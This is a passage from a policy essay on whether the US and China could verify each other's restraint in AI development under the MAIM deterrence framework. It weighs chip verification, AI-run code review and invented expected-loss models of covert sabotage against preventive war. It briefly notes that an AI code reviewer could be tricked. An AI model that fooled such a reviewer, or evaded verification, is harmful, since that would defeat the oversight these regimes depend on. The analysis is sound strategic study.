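| Location checks | That a chip is near a known server | Where the chip is | Chips in transit, and what any chip is doing | Early prototype |
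| On-site inspection | That working chips are where the owner says | Whatever inspectors see | Undeclared sites | In use for exports |
| Workload monitoring | Whether declared chips do the declared kind of work | Power patterns or data fingerprints | Undeclared sites, and research that looks like permitted work | Tested on one chip |

None of the hardware methods deals well with better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight high-end chips' worth of computing power for about half of the algorithmic advances in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more chips to find out which advances matter, which makes their work easier to detect.

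For declared labs, Scher again proposes having AI systems review code and report violations without revealing trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the review took place every time and that nobody could trick the reviewer. This makes AI review the hardest method to trust, though it is the only one that could show directly whether a lab is automating its research. The methods that reveal the least provide little evidence of that.

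### Where governments stand

When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he was unsure because China might not pause too. Cankaya and colleagues quote the exchange as evidence that restraint by one country alone is contentious. Baker and colleagues reported the same year that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind. Reliable verification could ease this fear, but the fear doesn't show that either country would host the other's inspectors.

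Congress has considered a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips that American companies export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would help the US government track American chips abroad, but it would not show other governments what American labs are doing.

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections elsewhere, at least on paper. Scher notes that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power. An AI lab probably holds more unrelated secrets than a chemical plant, but the treaty shows that governments do not always reject such terms.

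Exchanging information would be a more modest start, and Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to do this about AI dangers. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI datacenters are and how capable their internal systems are. Neither side could tell from a list of datacenters alone whether it was complete, but each could check the other's list. If China declared 40 sites and American satellites found a 41st, Washington could ask about that building.

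## Does lasting doubt push a rival to strike first?

Great powers are always unsure what their rivals are doing, and they rarely go to war over it. So even if no state can prove its restraint, proponents of the verification objection still have to explain why suspicion would lead to an attack.

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that poor observability can lead to two mistakes. A state that sabotages a harmless project on a false alarm may face retaliation, but one that misses a real race could lose its independence. A government that sees signs of a breakthrough could wait for better information, but it might choose sabotage if it decides that retaliation would be easier to bear than permanent domination.

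Fear of being attacked could add to the pressure. Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral", in which each government expects that a rival that thinks superintelligence is close will attack, and so concludes that it must attack first. Similarly, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expect each side to study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

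The spiral is weaker than it looks, however. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a preemptive attack, meant to strike before the enemy does, from a preventive one, meant to fight sooner rather than later. A preemptive nuclear strike can destroy missiles before the enemy launches them. But wrecking a Chinese datacenter would leave China's missiles and hackers free to hit American datacenters, unless the Chinese one was running the AI that China would use to attack. Striking first would mainly keep Washington from falling behind if its own projects were hit later. The pressure to strike is therefore mostly preventive, and it depends on how likely each side thinks the other is to be racing.

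*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries in the game choose sabotage, and the option of preemptive strikes makes matters worse. The model shows that the fear of a first strike is coherent, but its results depend on the payoffs Root assigns.

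### When an attack looks better than waiting

A simple calculation shows how much suspicion it takes to make an attack attractive. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose Washington is deciding whether to attack a Chinese AI project, where:

- *p* is the chance that China is racing;
- *L* is Washington's loss if China wins;
- *C* is the cost of attacking, including the risk of retaliation;
- *s* is the chance that an attack stops the project.

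If Washington waits, its expected loss is *pL*. If it attacks, it loses *C* for certain, and it also loses *L* if China is racing and the attack fails, so its expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Attacking has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *C*/(*sL*).

If *L* is 100 and *s* is 0.5, an overt strike that does Washington 20 units of harm is better than waiting once Washington thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that China is racing. For covert sabotage that does it only 5 units of harm, the threshold is 10 percent. If Washington initially puts the chance at 30 percent, it has reason to sabotage the project but not to bomb it.

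Now suppose China admits inspectors, who wrongly flag 10 percent of restrained states as racing. The table compares inspectors who catch 80 percent of racing states with inspectors who catch 30 percent.

| What Washington learns | Chance that China is racing | Attacks that beat waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% | Covert sabotage |
| Good inspectors find nothing | 9% | None |
| Poor inspectors find nothing | 25% | Covert sabotage |
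| Good inspectors raise an alarm | 77% | Covert sabotage, overt strike |
| Poor inspectors raise an alarm | 56% | Covert sabotage, overt strike |

If China is showing restraint, it gains little by admitting the unreliable inspectors. Even if they find nothing, Washington still has reason to sabotage the project. There is also a 10 percent chance that the inspectors raise a false alarm, which would make even an overt strike look better to Washington than waiting.

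The model leaves out two important things: the option to wait, which might give Washington better information, and each side's reasoning about the other, including how China might respond if it merely expected an attack. The model also gives sabotage and an overt strike the same chance of success, so sabotage always comes out ahead. In reality, a government might turn to missiles if it thought sabotage would achieve too little.

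### Does verification have to be perfect?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which came out before the MAIM paper, argues that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

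In their illustration, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and its rival scores 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even very rough verification could provide that much confidence.

The choice depends heavily on the payoffs, though. If racing alone scored 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and trust would not help. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that states tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they see in haste, and that cooperation becomes more stable when they think the risks are larger. So Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on leaders taking the dangers of winning seriously.

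Even if they are right, their threshold mainly concerns whether a state should join the race, while the worked example concerns whether it should sabotage a rival. At 30 percent suspicion, Washington could sensibly decide not to race and still want to sabotage Chinese datacenters. Verification good enough to prevent a race may therefore not be good enough to prevent attacks. It also has to reduce suspicion by more when suspicion starts high. If Washington started at 60 percent, a clean report from the good inspectors would lower its suspicion only to 25 percent.

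Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals will have "ample confirmation" of a state's hostile intentions if it hardens its AI projects and dismisses demands for transparency even after the rivals begin to escalate.

Refusing inspection is weak evidence that a state is racing if restrained states often refuse too, and they have good reason to, since inspectors can expose secrets. Suppose Washington sees a 30 percent chance that a rival is racing, and that 90 percent of racing states and 70 percent of restrained ones would refuse inspection. A refusal would then raise Washington's estimate only to about 36 percent. If just 20 percent of restrained states would refuse, the estimate would rise to about 66 percent. Safer inspections would therefore make a refusal stronger evidence of racing, because restrained states would have less reason to refuse.

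Hendrycks and Khoja describe more than a single refusal, and hardening is further evidence that a state is racing. If 60 percent of racing states harden their datacenters and only 20 percent of restrained ones do, the chance that a state that both refuses and hardens is racing rises to about 62 percent. But early sabotage weakens this evidence, because a restrained state that has just been attacked will also want better defenses. If half of restrained states would harden after an attack, the figure falls to about 40 percent.

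### Would any race be just as dangerous?

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that any race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM, and this applies to early and mistaken attacks too. They argue that MAIM makes such attacks less likely by adding clear escalation ladders, talks about red lines and, eventually, verification.

They also suggest that the option of sabotage may prevent war. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The worked example partly supports this. At 30 percent suspicion, covert sabotage cuts Washington's expected loss from 30 to 20, so a government with that option has less reason to consider a missile strike.

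But MAIM also makes sabotage more attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of attacks on superintelligence projects, which would lower the cost of attacking. They also want states not to harden their projects too heavily, which would make attacks more likely to succeed. If the cost of covert sabotage fell from 5 to 3 and its chance of success rose from 50 to 80 percent, sabotage would beat waiting whenever suspicion exceeded about 4 percent. A clean report from the good inspectors leaves suspicion at 9 percent, so it would no longer make waiting the better choice.

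MAIM's supporters can answer that deterrence should lower suspicion as well. If Washington knows that Beijing expects sabotage, it has some reason to think Beijing is not racing. But to offset the cheaper and more effective attacks in this example, deterrence would have to cut Washington's initial suspicion from 30 percent to below 15 percent. It is unclear whether deterrence could do that, especially if Washington thinks Beijing believes it can race undetected.

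Preparing to enforce the regime may also alarm the other side. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out at what point and how they might stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). An exercise is a sensible way to find out that a plan won't work, but Chinese officials who heard about it could not easily tell whether Washington was exploring an option or getting ready to use it.

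The reply is more convincing about missile strikes than about covert sabotage. Mueller thinks major wars will remain the easiest to deter because the losses they would bring are obvious, while limited attacks can seem to need fewer resources, carry less risk and be easier to hide. A saboteur who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. MAIM might therefore make large attacks less likely but small ones more common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the small attacks grow into large wars.

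### Staying vulnerable instead of proving restraint

MAIM's supporters can also argue that a state does not need to prove its restraint if its rivals know they can stop it later. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other. Delaney suggests that states that favor MAIM should forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more and carry out cyberattacks more effectively, which would make physical strikes less likely.

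Being able to sabotage a rival's project later makes waiting safer, which is the best reason to think that lasting doubt need not lead to an early attack. Suppose Washington will know for certain in six months whether China is racing, and China cannot win before then. If covert sabotage will still have a 50 percent chance of success, Washington's expected loss is 16.5 from waiting and 20 from sabotaging the project now, so it should wait. If China is hardening its datacenters and the chance will fall to 30 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 22.5, and Washington should act now. In this example, it should wait only if sabotage will still have at least a 38 percent chance of working.

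A state can therefore ease the pressure on rivals to strike first by showing that it will stay vulnerable, which is often easier than showing that it is not racing. Rivals can see whether a datacenter is above ground. But they would still worry about hidden projects, because a state could leave 20 known datacenters exposed while racing in another that nobody has found.

Mueller adds that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. It may need strong security to keep out terrorists, criminals and foreign thieves, but the same defenses would make sabotage harder. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and might refuse to leave their datacenters exposed. The industry is also so large and has so much spare capacity that making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult.

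### Why leaders might hold back

Poor intelligence can also make leaders more cautious. Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers who warned of a hair-trigger balance, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. Part of the reason is that there is no obvious point at which to start one. Mueller likewise says leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. China might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy the results, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive.

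Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low, but thought preventive war was more likely when a state was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it was trying to prevent one. MAIM's supporters mostly worry that a state that is behind will attack the leader, but this finding suggests that an attack by the leader is the greater risk. Doubt would still matter, because a leader protecting its monopoly would have to guess how quickly its rivals were catching up.

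Katzke and Futerman cite less reassuring evidence from a war game about the race to advanced AI, in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players risk much less than real leaders do, so this is weak evidence about how often governments would attack, but it does show that people placed in that position readily think of attacking.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than the technology. James Fearon, in a chapter in the same volume as Mueller's, argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, so even a state with a large lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If leaders agreed, they would have much less to fear from losing the race. When *L* in the worked example is reduced from 100 to 30, the threshold for covert sabotage rises from 10 to 33 percent, and an overt strike is never better than waiting.

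But leaders may not agree. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive American response. The newsletter Import AI reports that a later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also ties the odds of attack to what leaders believe. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to take superintelligence seriously. Governments need to do so to manage its dangers, but it could also make them more willing to attack.

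The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons Iraq no longer had, shows that a government can start a preventive war on poor intelligence. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro use the war as their main case in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, the threat of attack keeps the peace if everyone can see whether a state is arming. If arming is hard to see, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence. They also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more often they will hit states that are not arming. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which relies on AI projects being easy to sabotage.

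The comparison with Iraq has limits. Iraq was far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, so Washington expected a manageable war. Some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. An open attack on Chinese or American datacenters would be much more dangerous for the attacker. The comparison applies better to covert sabotage, which can seem low-risk even against a nuclear power.

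### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect their societies and AI infrastructure against attack. They could hide the infrastructure and spread it across more sites.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and to prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A state that expects to withstand whatever its rival builds has less reason to attack early, and its rival gains less by attacking it.

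These proposals would make proof of restraint less important, though some would also make it harder to obtain. Hidden and scattered datacenters, for example, are harder to sabotage but also harder to inspect. A promise not to attack is also hard to verify, because a state may not be able to tell whether a training run failed by accident or sabotage, or who was responsible.

Even partial reassurance can be useful. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained the ability. They think rivals would find this promise hard to believe if they were certain that America would gain overwhelming power and want to use it. But rivals will probably be unsure about both, so a modest increase in their confidence in American restraint might be enough to keep them from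 going to war.

Mazarr argues for resilience because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. In that case, no single breakthrough would let one state dominate the others, and each would have time to adapt. Mazarr accepts that leaders could feel differently if they faced one decisive threshold. An intelligence recursion could be such a threshold if it turned a lead of a few months into a very large one. A state that had only prepared to survive attacks might then be too far behind to catch up.
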